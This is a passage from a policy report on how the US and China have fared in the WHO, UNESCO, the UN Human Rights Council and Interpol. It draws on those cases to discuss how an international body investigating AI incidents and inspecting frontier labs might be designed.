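One member of SAGO resigned and three asked to have their names removed from the report, Global News reported. But 23 of the original 27 members defended the work in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, and wrote that there could be no certainty without more data. HHS complained in 2026 that a WHO report had rejected the possibility that scientists created the virus, even though China had refused to provide data. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, had said the group would reconsider all four of its hypotheses if new information appeared.

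### Taiwan's exclusion

The WHO's treatment of Taiwan is the clearest case of it meeting a Chinese political demand. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to it taking part in UN agencies as a separate state. In 1972, the World Health Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Taiwan attended as an observer, under the name "Chinese Taipei", from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on better terms with Beijing. The WHO stopped inviting Taiwan in 2017, after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

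China's position had changed, while neither the WHO's rules nor Taiwan's medical expertise had changed in a way that would explain the reversal. The director-general's nationality does not explain it either, since Margaret Chan of Hong Kong, whom China had nominated, was in office both when the invitations began and when they stopped.

The WHO's stated aim is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, which is hard to reconcile with excluding the health officials of Taiwan's more than 23 million people. On this one issue, the WHO comes close to meeting the definition of capture. However, most WHO members recognize Beijing, and they have repeatedly declined to put Taiwan's participation on the Assembly's agenda. Some do so to please China, while others have territorial disputes of their own and dislike the precedent. China prevails on Taiwan through a majority it has courted for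 decades, but this does not give it the same influence over vaccine advice or the budget.

US officials have linked Taiwan's exclusion to the WHO's early response to COVID-19. Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill said that the WHO had ignored a Taiwanese warning in late 2019, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. Taiwan emailed the WHO on 31 December 2019, citing news reports of at least seven unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, noting that patients had been isolated, and asking for more information. Taiwanese officials argue that any doctor would have understood isolation as a sign of possible contagion. But Taiwan did not say in the email that the virus was spreading between people, and the WHO had learned of the cluster from Wuhan's notice that day. The exclusion probably did more harm by keeping Taiwanese experts out of later technical discussions.

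### What American and Chinese money bought

Trump's claim that China paid nearly 90% less than the United States is roughly right for total contributions but wrong for compulsory dues. In 2022 and 2023 the United States gave the WHO $1.28 billion in total and China gave $0.16 billion, about 87% less, according to Leclerc. But in the order, Trump complains specifically about "assessed payments", the compulsory dues that depend mainly on the size of a country's economy. The American share of these was 22% and China's was 15.3%, so China owed about 30% less.

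Most of the difference came from voluntary gifts. The United States gave about $570 million a year this way, five times its average dues, according to HHS. Leclerc found that donors tie more than 85% of all voluntary funding to particular programmes. American money therefore had a large effect on which diseases the WHO worked on. American government staff also worked in the WHO's offices. Tedros told the executive board in February 2026 that he wanted a WHO that was no longer "a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*.

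This money did not get Taiwan into the Assembly or American investigators into Wuhan. China paid an eighth as much, but it kept Taiwan out because it had diplomatic support, and it got favourable terms for the 2021 mission because it controlled the territory and data the mission needed.

The American withdrawal has improved China's relative position, though China has been slow to spend more. It now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025, China pledged another $500 million over five years. 林 reported 17 months later that no record of a payment could be found.

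*China nominates health official to lead WHO* (Mistreanu and Keaten, 2026) reported that in October 2026 China nominated a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros in an election due in May 2027. She is one of seven candidates. According to Health Policy Watch's *Candidate Song* (2026), she also has a post in the Communist Party-led women's federation, and she lost a 2023 race to lead the WHO's Western Pacific office. Critics of Chinese influence will notice the federation post, but the 2023 loss shows that China could not secure a much smaller post in its own region.

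### The Health Regulations and national sovereignty

The WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations by consensus in June 2024, before Trump returned to office. They added a "pandemic emergency" category for the most serious threats, along with commitments to fairer access to medical supplies, New India Abroad reported. Rubio and Kennedy rejected the changes on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. They said the amendments risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", according to RTHK's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025). VOA's *The World Health Organization*, an American government editorial, claimed the WHO could order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide under the amendments.

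The amended regulations do not support that claim. They still define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. Experts consulted for the fact-check *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called the claim "entirely untrue". It better fits an earlier stage of the talks, when some governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding", but negotiators dropped that proposal.

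Two narrower objections have more basis. The first is that the amended rules call for governments to develop the ability to address misinformation, which could worry an administration concerned about free speech, although each government chooses how to do it. The second is that changes to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. This is an unusual procedure, and a government that missed the deadline could acquire new duties without actively agreeing to them. But the same procedure let the United States refuse with a single notice, and Italy refused too, according to 9colonne. Under such a rule, an outvoted state can avoid being bound if it rejects the changes before the deadline.

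The administration also resists texts that create no duties. The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the United States, Argentina and Israel voted against a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics that 153 countries supported.

### Investigating an AI incident

An international body that investigated AI incidents could depend on its host's cooperation even more than the WHO depended on China's. Once COVID-19 reached other countries, their scientists could study the virus for themselves. After a serious failure at a frontier lab, most of the evidence might be logs, internal messages and the model, all on the company's servers. Staff could delete logs as routine housekeeping before anyone asked for them. The rules would therefore have to require labs to preserve records as soon as an incident occurred, and set a deadline for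 handing them over.

If investigators had to negotiate for each file, their leaders would have the same reason to flatter the United States or China that Tedros had in January 2020. A right of access like the one some arms inspectors have would reduce this pressure. If states refused this right, the body could at least publish what it had requested and what it had not received. SAGO did this for COVID-19, but more than five years after the outbreak. With a list published within weeks, other governments could have judged how much to trust the early findings.

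The 2021 mission also shows why the state under investigation should not help choose the investigators or approve their conclusions. The state could still correct factual errors and ask the investigators to remove trade secrets, with its requests on record. Investigators who lack key data should also avoid verdicts like "extremely unlikely", which readers can easily mistake for the result of a full inquiry.

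The United States could just as well be the state withholding data. It would have security and commercial reasons to keep foreign investigators away from a lab's most capable model. Chinese officials might then call the investigating body an American instrument, citing evidence much like what American officials cite against the WHO.

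## UNESCO and the repeated American withdrawals

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, more often than it has left any other UN body. It withdrew at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, withdrew again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. The departures had different causes and results, so they offer a rough test of what a large member gains by leaving.

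UNESCO's assembly, the General Conference, meets every two years and gives each member one vote. The organization's board has 58 members. In the early 1980s the United States paid 25% of the compulsory dues.

### The 1984 withdrawal

In the 1970s developing countries began calling for a "new world information and communication order". They argued that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news, entertainment and advertising, and covered poorer countries badly. Many Western governments agreed there was an imbalance but disliked the proposed remedies, as Bite and McHugh explained in *UNESCO Membership* (2003), a briefing for the US Congress. A draft declaration of 1976 would have made states responsible for the international activities of "all mass media under their jurisdiction", which Western delegates saw as an invitation to control the press. Other proposals would have licensed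 journalists or imposed codes of conduct on them.

UNESCO never adopted a licensing scheme, and Congress had passed a law in 1982 that would have stopped American payments if UNESCO had done so. If one bloc had pushed such a scheme through, it would have come close to capturing the organization, because UNESCO's constitution commits it to the free flow of ideas.

The Western states did lose votes on the budget. In 1982 members voted for a real budget increase of 4% to 6%, although the countries that opposed it or abstained paid 85% of the dues, by the State Department's count. A year later the Conference approved a $374.4 million budget by 126 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions and only the United States against. American officials calculated that this budget represented real growth of up to 5.5%, while the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, said it had fallen by 13% in constant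 dollars.

The other complaint was about M'Bow's management. In 1984, congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that he made most of the important decisions and many of the routine ones himself, and that member states barely supervised him. A US official cited a survey in which only 3% of UNESCO's employees thought promotions depended on merit. The audit and the survey were evidence that the secretariat was badly run, but they did not show that staff were working for their home governments.

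### Whether leaving produced reform

The United States gave notice in December 1983 that it would leave UNESCO. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year, and UNESCO made some of its concessions in the meantime. The board set up a committee on reform and recommended a no-growth budget for 1986 and 1987. M'Bow offered to let an American subordinate fill some posts. The State Department called these steps inadequate, partly because members had rejected American proposals to protect the Western minority, and the United States left at the end of 1984. Britain and Singapore followed a year later.

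UNESCO's budget then shrank by 14.3% in real terms in 1986 and 1987, according to GAO's *UNESCO* (1992), but the auditors found very little management reform until after November 1987, when members replaced M'Bow with Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist. Mayor let other managers make decisions, and the board began to examine budgets properly. UNESCO also cut its activities from 2,041 to 1,354. Because it relabelled activities from one budget to the next, GAO staff used computer analysis and checked several thousand spending items to make sure the cuts were real, Conahan (1992) told Congress in *UNESCO*. About 73% of the staff still worked at the Paris headquarters, almost the same share as in 1984.

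Supporters of withdrawal can reasonably claim part of the credit. Losing a quarter of its dues forced UNESCO to cut its budget, and the remaining Western members' fear of further departures made it easier to replace M'Bow. In 2001 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had been among UNESCO's harshest critics, judged the organization "much closer to U.S. positions" than in 1984, but still thought membership was not worth the cost.

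But the timing fits other explanations too. In October 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, blamed his own country for the "exaggerated ideological approach" that had damaged tolerance at UNESCO. The end of the Cold War would have calmed many political disputes there whether or not the United States was a member. The largest staff cuts came after Koichiro Matsuura of Japan took over in 1999 and abolished half the senior posts, when the United States had been away for 15 years. In 1995 President Bill Clinton had acknowledged UNESCO's progress but said there was no money to rejoin, which gave its managers little reason to expect a reward for further reform.

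Leonard Sussman, who criticized the information order but opposed withdrawal, blamed some of UNESCO's faults on about 15 years of American "apathy". He complained that the United States had not given even its closest allies a specific list of grievances, Kroeger reported in *UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform*. Britain's notice of withdrawal was more useful because it named nine areas in which UNESCO would have to improve, so the other members knew what would prevent Britain from leaving.

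### Palestine's admission and the lost American vote

On 31 October 2011 the General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions, according to UN News' *UNESCO votes to admit Palestine as full member* (2011). The motion reached the required two-thirds majority only because abstentions did not count, as 62% of the 173 states that took part voted yes. France voted yes and Britain abstained, so the result is hard to attribute to a rival of the United States.

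Two laws from the 1990s then cut off US funding for UNESCO. One bans funding for any UN agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states. The other bans it for any agency that admits as a state a group without the "internationally recognized attributes of statehood". Neither law let the president waive the ban. Barack Obama opposed Palestine's admission but wanted to keep funding UNESCO, so he asked Congress for a waiver, which it did not grant.

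UNESCO lost about $80 million a year, or 22% of its regular budget. It cut staff travel costs by 73% and had 311 vacant posts by the end of 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference because it owed more than two years' dues. It kept its seat and vote on the board but could no longer vote on the budget or the choice of director-general.

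The cut did not undo Palestine's admission. The Heritage Foundation's *Do Not Reward UNESCO for Granting the Palestine Authority Membership* argued that the cut had worked elsewhere, by persuading 16 other UN agencies to tell the Palestinians that they were not welcome for the time being. The argument has some merit, since the UN's industrial development agency, which Palestine joined in 2018, had no American dues to lose because the United States had left in 1996. An automatic penalty may deter organizations that have not yet acted, even if it cannot reverse a decision already made.

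The Trump administration announced the second withdrawal in October 2017. It cited anti-Israel bias, the need for reform and "mounting arrears", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017). The United States owed more than $550 million in dues, which had built up because of American law. Earlier that year, UNESCO had listed the Old City of Hebron, in the West Bank, as a World Heritage site associated with Palestine. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, called the listing an "affront to history".

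### The return in 2023 and the AI Recommendation

President Joe Biden's administration justified rejoining UNESCO largely by citing competition with China. In March 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that UNESCO was working on rules and norms for AI, and that China was its largest contributor while the United States was not taking part. Congress had already allowed the president to waive the funding bans for UNESCO if this would help counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests. UNESCO's member states approved the return in June by 132 votes to 10. According to Kim (2025), the administration planned to pay more than $600 million in back dues.

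By then UNESCO had finished its main text on AI, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 members, including China, adopted in November 2021. UNESCO had commissioned, drafted and negotiated it entirely while the United States was not a member.

The Recommendation requires very little of states. Under UNESCO's constitution, members must submit a recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and later report on what they have done. Governments apply the contents voluntarily, and a government that reports having done nothing faces no penalty. UNESCO cannot inspect a company or stop a training run. Dozens of governments have used its questionnaire to assess how ready they are to apply the text.

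The text of the Recommendation does not suggest that China controlled the drafting. It contains a line that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", two practices for which Western governments regularly criticise China. It also relies heavily on human rights law, calls for privacy safeguards and human oversight, and has a chapter on gender equality. These parts read much more like European policy than Chinese policy. A 24-member expert group led by the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem wrote the first draft, and its members included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

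A passage on national sovereignty over data, which lets states regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, is closer to what China wants. But it also requires states to comply with international law, including the right to privacy, and India and many European governments want control over data too. Other provisions, on the environment and on help for poorer countries, reflect the interests of UNESCO's developing-country majority. The text is a compromise built around Western human rights principles, and there is no good evidence that China captured it.

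China could accept the surveillance clause without changing anything, because the clause wasn't binding. A binding version would probably have been much harder to negotiate. The text is still good evidence against the claim that American absence let China write UNESCO's AI ethics, but it is little guide to how China would behave in a body that could enforce its rules.

### The 2025 review and the third withdrawal

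*Executive Order 14199* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 4 February 2025, ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and started two reviews. The secretary of state had 90 days to review "how and if" UNESCO supported American interests, and to examine any antisemitism or anti-Israel sentiment within it. He had 180 days to review every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty it was party to, and to determine whether each was "contrary to the interests of the United States" and, if so, whether it could be reformed.

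The State Department announced the UNESCO withdrawal on 22 July 2025. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural* (Bruce, 2025), its spokesperson objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and its admission of Palestine. She did not mention China or AI. UNESCO could do little about the objection to Palestine, because its constitution provides for expelling a member only if the UN has expelled that member, and Palestine is not a UN member.

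UNESCO also depended less on American money than it once had. Director-General Audrey Azoulay said the United States now supplied 8% of the organization's overall budget, and that it had found other donors since the previous withdrawal. The French Foreign Ministry's *United Nations* (2025) credits reforms she began in 2018 with a stronger consensus among members. If that is right, the United States left again even though UNESCO had become less divided after the second American exit.

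The wider review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026, in which Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the 66 as redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or opposed to American interests (Karsu, *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*). These criteria could cover a well-run organization whose policies the administration dislikes, and the memorandum gives no separate reason for any of the 66.

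None of the listed bodies exists mainly to write rules for AI, but several deal with digital matters. According to the list in Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), they include:

- the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet and has issued statements on AI
- the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity
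- the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, which works on dangers such as disinformation and cyberattacks
- the UN University, which publishes research on AI policy
- the UN System Chief Executives Board, through which UN agencies coordinate their work, including on AI.

Fear of Chinese capture cannot explain all of these choices. China and Russia belong to neither the Freedom Online Coalition nor the hybrid threats centre, whose members are mostly American allies. The Center for Global Development noted that the United States also stayed in most of the organizations it reviewed, and the International Telecommunication Union is not on the withdrawal list. The review continued after January, and in September 2026 the administration left a European anti-corruption watchdog, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

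### What China gained at UNESCO

Critics of the withdrawals argue that they benefit China. In *Here We Go Again*, Cottiero and Haggard (2025) note that by 2020 China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget and was also making larger voluntary contributions. Some of this money pays for education projects in Africa with Chinese partners, which can lead to lasting contracts and relationships. Cottiero and Haggard argue that China can take the lead in setting UNESCO's standards for AI in education, where its interest in controlling online content may conflict with Western views on privacy.

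In May 2019, five months after the second American exit took effect, China hosted a UNESCO conference that produced the *Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education*, a set of non-binding recommendations to governments. The host of such a meeting can influence which subjects delegates discuss and which companies and researchers they meet. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) warns that UNESCO's work on generative AI in schools will include fewer American experts and examples after 2026.

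Other cases suggest that American membership does not prevent Chinese influence. In 2017, before the second exit, UNESCO listed a plateau in Qinghai province as a World Heritage site despite protests from Tibetan activists, who feared that China would use the listing to move nomads off the land. In February 2025, when the United States was again a full member, a UNESCO language conference dropped a Uyghur linguist as a speaker after he criticised China's treatment of Uyghurs. Cottiero and Haggard report both as examples of Chinese influence.

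China seems to have preferred that the United States stay out of UNESCO. In 2023, China and Russia were among the ten states that voted against readmitting the United States, even though its return would bring UNESCO more than $600 million.

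## Elections to the UN Human Rights Council

The United States has also left the UN Human Rights Council twice, in 2018 and 2025. American officials objected to the Council's treatment of Israel and to the governments that win seats on it. The Council's 47 member states review every UN member's human rights record, appoint experts to report on particular countries and send fact-finding missions, but they cannot punish anyone. The General Assembly wrote the Council's election rules in 2006 partly to keep unsuitable governments out, so the results since then are a good test of whether such rules work. An AI body would also have to keep unsuitable governments out if its members elected a board to decide which labs to inspect.

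### The rules of 2006

The Council replaced the Commission on Human Rights, whose members had included some of the governments it most needed to investigate. Libya, then ruled by Muammar Gaddafi, chaired the Commission in 2003, and Sudan won another term in 2004 while its forces were attacking civilians in Darfur. The US ambassador, John Bolton, told the General Assembly that too many countries had wanted seats to shield themselves from criticism or to criticise others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Establishes New Human Rights Council by Vote* (2006). Cuba's ambassador agreed that the Commission was discredited but blamed American and European double standards.

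*Human Rights Council* (2006), the UN General Assembly's founding resolution for the body, divides its 47 seats among the UN's regional groups. Africa and Asia have 13 each, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, Western Europe and others seven, and Eastern Europe six. The whole Assembly votes on each candidate by secret ballot. A candidate needs votes from a majority of all UN members, now 97 of 193, so a state that is absent or leaves a candidate off its ballot reduces that candidate's chances. Members serve three-year terms and cannot serve more than two in a row.

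Any government can stand for election, whatever its human rights record. Voters "shall take into account" each candidate's contribution to human rights and its pledges, but nobody can check whether they did, because the ballot is secret. If a member commits "gross and systematic violations" of human rights, the General Assembly can suspend it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

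Bolton thought these rules were too weak and asked for a vote on the resolution, which passed 170 to 4. Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau voted no with the United States.

### Elections without opponents

A regional group can avoid a contest by running a clean slate, putting forward only as many candidates as it has seats to fill. All five groups did this in October 2025 and again in October 2026. This has now happened six times since 2008, according to *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organization that supports human rights activists. In the years between 2010 and 2024 when there was any competition, ISHR counted at most two groups with a contested race.

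Before the 2025 vote, UN Watch (2025), an advocacy group that often accuses the UN of bias against Israel, rated the 14 candidates on their human rights and UN voting records. The table shows these ratings alongside each candidate's vote count from ISHR's *#HRCelections2025* (2025).

| UN Watch's rating | Candidates and votes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Vietnam 180, Angola 179, Pakistan 178, Iraq 175, Egypt 173 | 177 |
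| Questionable | Mauritius 181, South Africa 178, India 177, Ecuador 171 | 177 |
| Qualified | Italy 179, Slovenia 176, Chile 173, Estonia 171, United Kingdom 161 | 172 |

UN Watch's ratings are open to dispute, but these totals show little sign that voters punished repression. Britain came last, 19 votes behind Vietnam, a one-party state.

Voters could have rejected any of the 14 candidates. UN Watch points out that an unopposed candidate who falls short of the required majority does not get the seat, so someone else can come forward. But defeating a candidate this way would take an enormous campaign. Egypt received 173 votes, so 77 of its supporters would have had to leave it off their ballots. Kofi Annan, who was secretary-general when the Council was created, had wanted members to need a two-thirds majority. That would have required at most 129 votes, if every UN member voted, and all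 14 candidates would still have won easily.

The 2026 winners were Burundi, Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia; Japan, Jordan, Kuwait and Nepal; Brazil, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay; Germany and Ireland; and Moldova and Ukraine. Six were already members (Xinhua, *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council*, 2026). Nigeria got 172 of 181 votes (Paulinus, *Nigeria, 14 other countries elected into UN Human Rights Council*, 2026), and Ukraine got 162 (Murdoch, *Ukraine wins seat on UN Human Rights Council*, 2026). The international campaign group Human Rights Watch objected most strongly to Burundi, which it accused of "abusive human rights conditions" and of failing to make meaningful reforms (Associated Press, *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries*, 2026).

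Asia nearly had a contest in 2026. ISHR's *Human Rights Council Elections 2026 Regional Candidates* (2025) lists Timor-Leste as a fifth candidate for the region's four seats, but it was not on the final list. Democracies also withdraw, as France once did from a race against Spain and Australia, giving both of them a seat. Human Rights Watch said France withdrew to avoid the embarrassment of losing in public. A clean slate therefore suits most of the governments involved, because the candidates avoid the risk of defeat and their neighbours avoid having to choose between them.

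### What happened when there was a contest

Several governments with poor human rights records have lost contested elections, but so have some with better records. Except for the 2020 figures, the vote counts below come from Human Rights Voices and an ISHR report on the election for the 2018–2020 term.

| Year | Regional group | Losing candidate | Last candidate to win a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Asia-Pacific | Malaysia, 129 | Afghanistan, 130 |
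| 2020 | Asia-Pacific | Saudi Arabia, 90 | China, 139 |
| 2022 | Asia-Pacific | South Korea, 123 | Kyrgyzstan, 126 |
| 2023 | Eastern Europe | Russia, 83 | Albania, 123 |
| 2023 | Latin America and Caribbean | Peru, 108 | Dominican Republic, 137 |
| 2024 | Asia-Pacific | Saudi Arabia, 117 | Marshall Islands, 124 |

Saudi Arabia's two defeats had different causes. In 2020, two years after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, it failed to reach the required 97 votes and would have lost even if nobody had run against it. In 2024 it got 117 votes, 20 more than it needed, and lost only because six states were competing for five seats and the Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, got seven votes more. In *United Nations Human Rights Council Elections 2025* (2025), FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, cited the 2024 defeat as proof that competition works.

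Russia ran in 2023 for one of two Eastern European seats, the year after the General Assembly had suspended it from the Council over the invasion of Ukraine. Bulgaria got 160 votes, Albania 123 and Russia 83. In the public vote on Russia's suspension, 82 states had voted against or abstained. These may not be the same states that voted for Russia in the secret ballot, but the similar totals suggest that its support had barely changed.

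Competition did not always favour the candidate with the better record. In 2022 South Korea lost to both Vietnam and Kyrgyzstan. In 2023 Cuba came first, with 146 votes, in the race that Peru lost. China's vote fell from 180 in 2016 to 139 in 2020, but it still won comfortably in the race that Saudi Arabia lost. In 2023 China ran unopposed and came last in its group with 154 votes. This prompted speculation that it would have lost a contested election, as Magnier reported in *China elected to UN Human Rights Council as Russia's bid is rejected*, but its win in the contested 2020 race makes that doubtful.

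A two-thirds requirement would have done little good in these races. It probably wouldn't have stopped any of the governments that won on uncontested slates, and Albania, Kyrgyzstan and the Marshall Islands, with 123 to 126 votes each, would have had trouble reaching it.

### The two suspensions

The Assembly has suspended only Libya and Russia from the Council. Libya won its seat in May 2010 with 155 votes. In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters, and the Council recommended suspension within days. The Assembly agreed on 1 March without a vote. It restored Libya's rights that November, after Gaddafi's government had fallen.

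Russia's suspension in April 2022 was far more divisive. Cuba's ambassador had warned about the suspension rule in 2006, pointing out that a state needed an absolute majority to join the Council but that fewer votes could remove it if enough others abstained. Russia had been elected with 158 votes. The 93 votes that suspended it were four fewer than it would have needed to be elected.

Cuba feared that the United States would use suspension against governments that disagreed with it. So far the Assembly has suspended members only in response to extreme violence, and many others accused of serious abuses have kept their seats. Governments seem reluctant to set a precedent that could be used against them or their allies.

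### Whether membership changes decisions

On 31 August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several other countries then asked the Council to debate the report, without proposing an investigation or a condemnation. On 6 October the Council rejected the request by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

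Clean slates helped China in this vote. Cameroon, Eritrea, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all voted against the debate, and all five had won their seats in October 2021, when no regional group had more candidates than seats. If states that wanted the debate had held two of the 19 opponents' seats, it would have gone ahead by 19 votes to 17. The United States, which also won its seat on a clean slate in 2021, voted for the debate.

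But competitive elections would have changed the result only if the new members had voted differently, and a good human rights record did not guarantee that. Namibia, a stable democracy, voted no, while Somalia, which the American research group Freedom House rated "not free", was the only African member to vote yes. Replacing Cameroon or Eritrea with another African state might well have given China another no vote or an abstention.

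The next day the Council voted to appoint an expert to monitor human rights inside Russia. The motion again got 17 votes, but this time it passed because only six states opposed it and 24 abstained. In both votes many members were unwilling to vote against the government concerned, but China also had 19 members vote on its side. This difference seems to reflect China's diplomatic and economic weight more than the Council's membership.

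States without a seat cannot vote, but they can still influence members' votes. In October 2021, a year after Saudi Arabia first lost an election to the Council, members voted 21 to 18 against renewing an inquiry into war crimes in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting. It was the first time the Council had voted down a resolution. Human rights groups blamed Saudi lobbying.

A seat on the Council does not always protect a member from scrutiny. On 6 October 2026 the Council extended the mandate of its expert on Burundi for another year, and Burundi's government rejected the decision, according to IWACU's *Le mandat du Rapporteur spécial sur les droits de l'homme au Burundi* (2026). The vote was 22 to 7, Ncube reported in *Burundi Loses 22 to 7 Vote on UN Rights Monitor* (2026). Burundi was a member at the time and won re-election a week later.

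The Council has also opened serious investigations despite its membership. It created inquiries on Syria in 2011, North Korea in 2013, Myanmar in 2017, Venezuela in 2019, Ukraine and Iran in 2022, and Sudan in 2023. Some of these votes were close. The Sudan inquiry passed by 19 to 16, with 12 abstentions, so a slightly different membership could have blocked it. Abstentions can also allow a minority of members to open an investigation. The Venezuela inquiry passed with the votes of 19 of the 47 members because only seven voted against it.

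Governments that dislike scrutiny have enough votes on the Council to protect a powerful state such as China, and sometimes a well-connected one such as Saudi Arabia, but they often fail to protect other states. This record doesn't fit the idea that one bloc controls the Council.

### Israel and the American departures

The Council's treatment of Israel is harder to defend. In 2007 its members adopted a permanent agenda with a separate item on "Palestine and other occupied Arab territories", the only item devoted to a single conflict or country. Abuses in North Korea or Syria come up under a general item on situations that need the Council's attention. A permanent item for one conflict is hard to reconcile with the founding resolution, which commits the Council to "non-selectivity".

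Support for resolutions critical of Israel extends beyond one bloc of authoritarian states, though. The UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2026) records that one such resolution passed in March 2026 by 24 votes to 4, with 19 abstentions. Iceland, Mexico, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland voted yes along with Egypt, Iraq, Pakistan and Qatar. Britain, France, Italy and Japan abstained, while Ethiopia and North Macedonia voted no. A government can reasonably object to the permanent agenda item and still think a particular resolution is justified.

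Ambassador Nikki Haley announced the first US withdrawal from the Council in June 2018, calling it a "cesspool of political bias". The United States had spent about a year seeking reforms, including an end to the separate agenda item on Israel and an easier way to remove members with very poor human rights records. Other governments, including friendly ones, were unwilling to reopen the rules, partly because they feared that hostile states would use the chance to weaken the Council.

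President Trump ordered the second US withdrawal in February 2025, in the same executive order that began the review of UNESCO. It had less practical effect than the first because the American term had ended a few weeks earlier. The United States no longer had a vote, so the main change was that it stopped participating as an observer.

Opponents of both departures argue that the Council did better when the United States was a member, and the record of its emergency meetings, called special sessions, partly supports this. The Council held 11 special sessions before the United States first took a seat in June 2009, and five of them concerned Israeli military action. It held 13 more during US membership through the end of 2015, and only two concerned Israel. American diplomats also helped win support for the inquiries on Syria and North Korea.

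The comparison is weaker than it looks, because four of those 13 sessions were about Syria, where civil war began in 2011. The Council would probably have met on Syria whoever its members were. It also created the Venezuelan inquiry after the United States had left. Membership did not get the United States the rule changes it wanted. When the Assembly reviewed the Council in 2011, it adopted the result by 154 votes to 4, and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations. American membership probably influenced which abuses the Council investigated more than it changed how the Council worked.

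### Choosing the board of an AI body

An AI body could set stricter conditions for board membership than the Human Rights Council does. Governments disagree about what a good human rights record is, and the resolution only asks voters to consider a candidate's record. Some conditions for AI oversight would be easier to check. A state could be ineligible if it had refused an inspection in the past three years, failed to report a serious incident or not passed the laws the treaty required. The treaty would have to list these conditions in advance and specify who decides whether a state has met them, so that a majority could not invent a condition to exclude a rival.

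The body could also refuse to accept clean slates. If a regional group offered too few candidates, voters could be allowed to write in any state from the region. A rule that only required one extra candidate would be easy to evade, since a group could persuade a friendly government to stand without campaigning. Even in a real contest, voters might still prefer a generous ally to a state that cooperates with inspectors.

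Contested elections would put the AI-leading states at risk of losing their seats. In 2001 the United States lost its seat on the old Commission after three European countries ran against it for three seats. A human rights body can work without the United States, but an AI board that lost the United States or China would be making rules for frontier labs without one of the two governments best able to enforce them. This is an argument for reserving seats for those states, as some other organizations do, and holding contested elections for the remaining seats.

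Suspension would need a higher threshold than the Council's. An AI-leading state would worry that during a trade dispute or a war, its allies might abstain, as many states did in the vote on Russia, and let a minority of members suspend it. If the rules had required a majority of all members as well as two-thirds of the votes cast, the vote to suspend Russia would have failed by four votes. But a threshold that high could also protect a state that had deceived inspectors, so a lighter, automatic penalty would also make sense. For example, a state that blocked an inspection could lose its board vote until it let the inspectors in.

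The treaty would also have to keep a suspended state under inspection. On the day it was suspended, Russia announced that it was quitting the Council. The Council could still investigate Russia, because it can examine any UN member and its investigators can interview refugees abroad. Inspectors of AI labs would have no such alternative if a government responded to suspension by closing its data centers to them.

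## Interpol's Red Notices and presidents

Interpol, the international police organization in Lyon, France, has 196 member countries. It passes information between national police forces but cannot arrest anyone. Its best-known tool is the Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a person pending extradition. A government that obtains one against an exiled critic can get that person jailed abroad. The government only has to get its request past Interpol's reviewers, and can do so without a majority of the members or an ally on the staff.

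### From a police bureau to a border post

According to Freedom for Eurasia, every member has a national central bureau, typically a division of its own police force. To request a Red Notice, the bureau needs an arrest warrant or court order from its own country. It sends Interpol's secretariat details that identify the person and describe the crime, which must be a serious ordinary offence such as murder, rape or fraud. According to INTERPOL's *Red Notices*, the rules exclude adultery, homosexual acts and, in most cases, defamation and private disputes.

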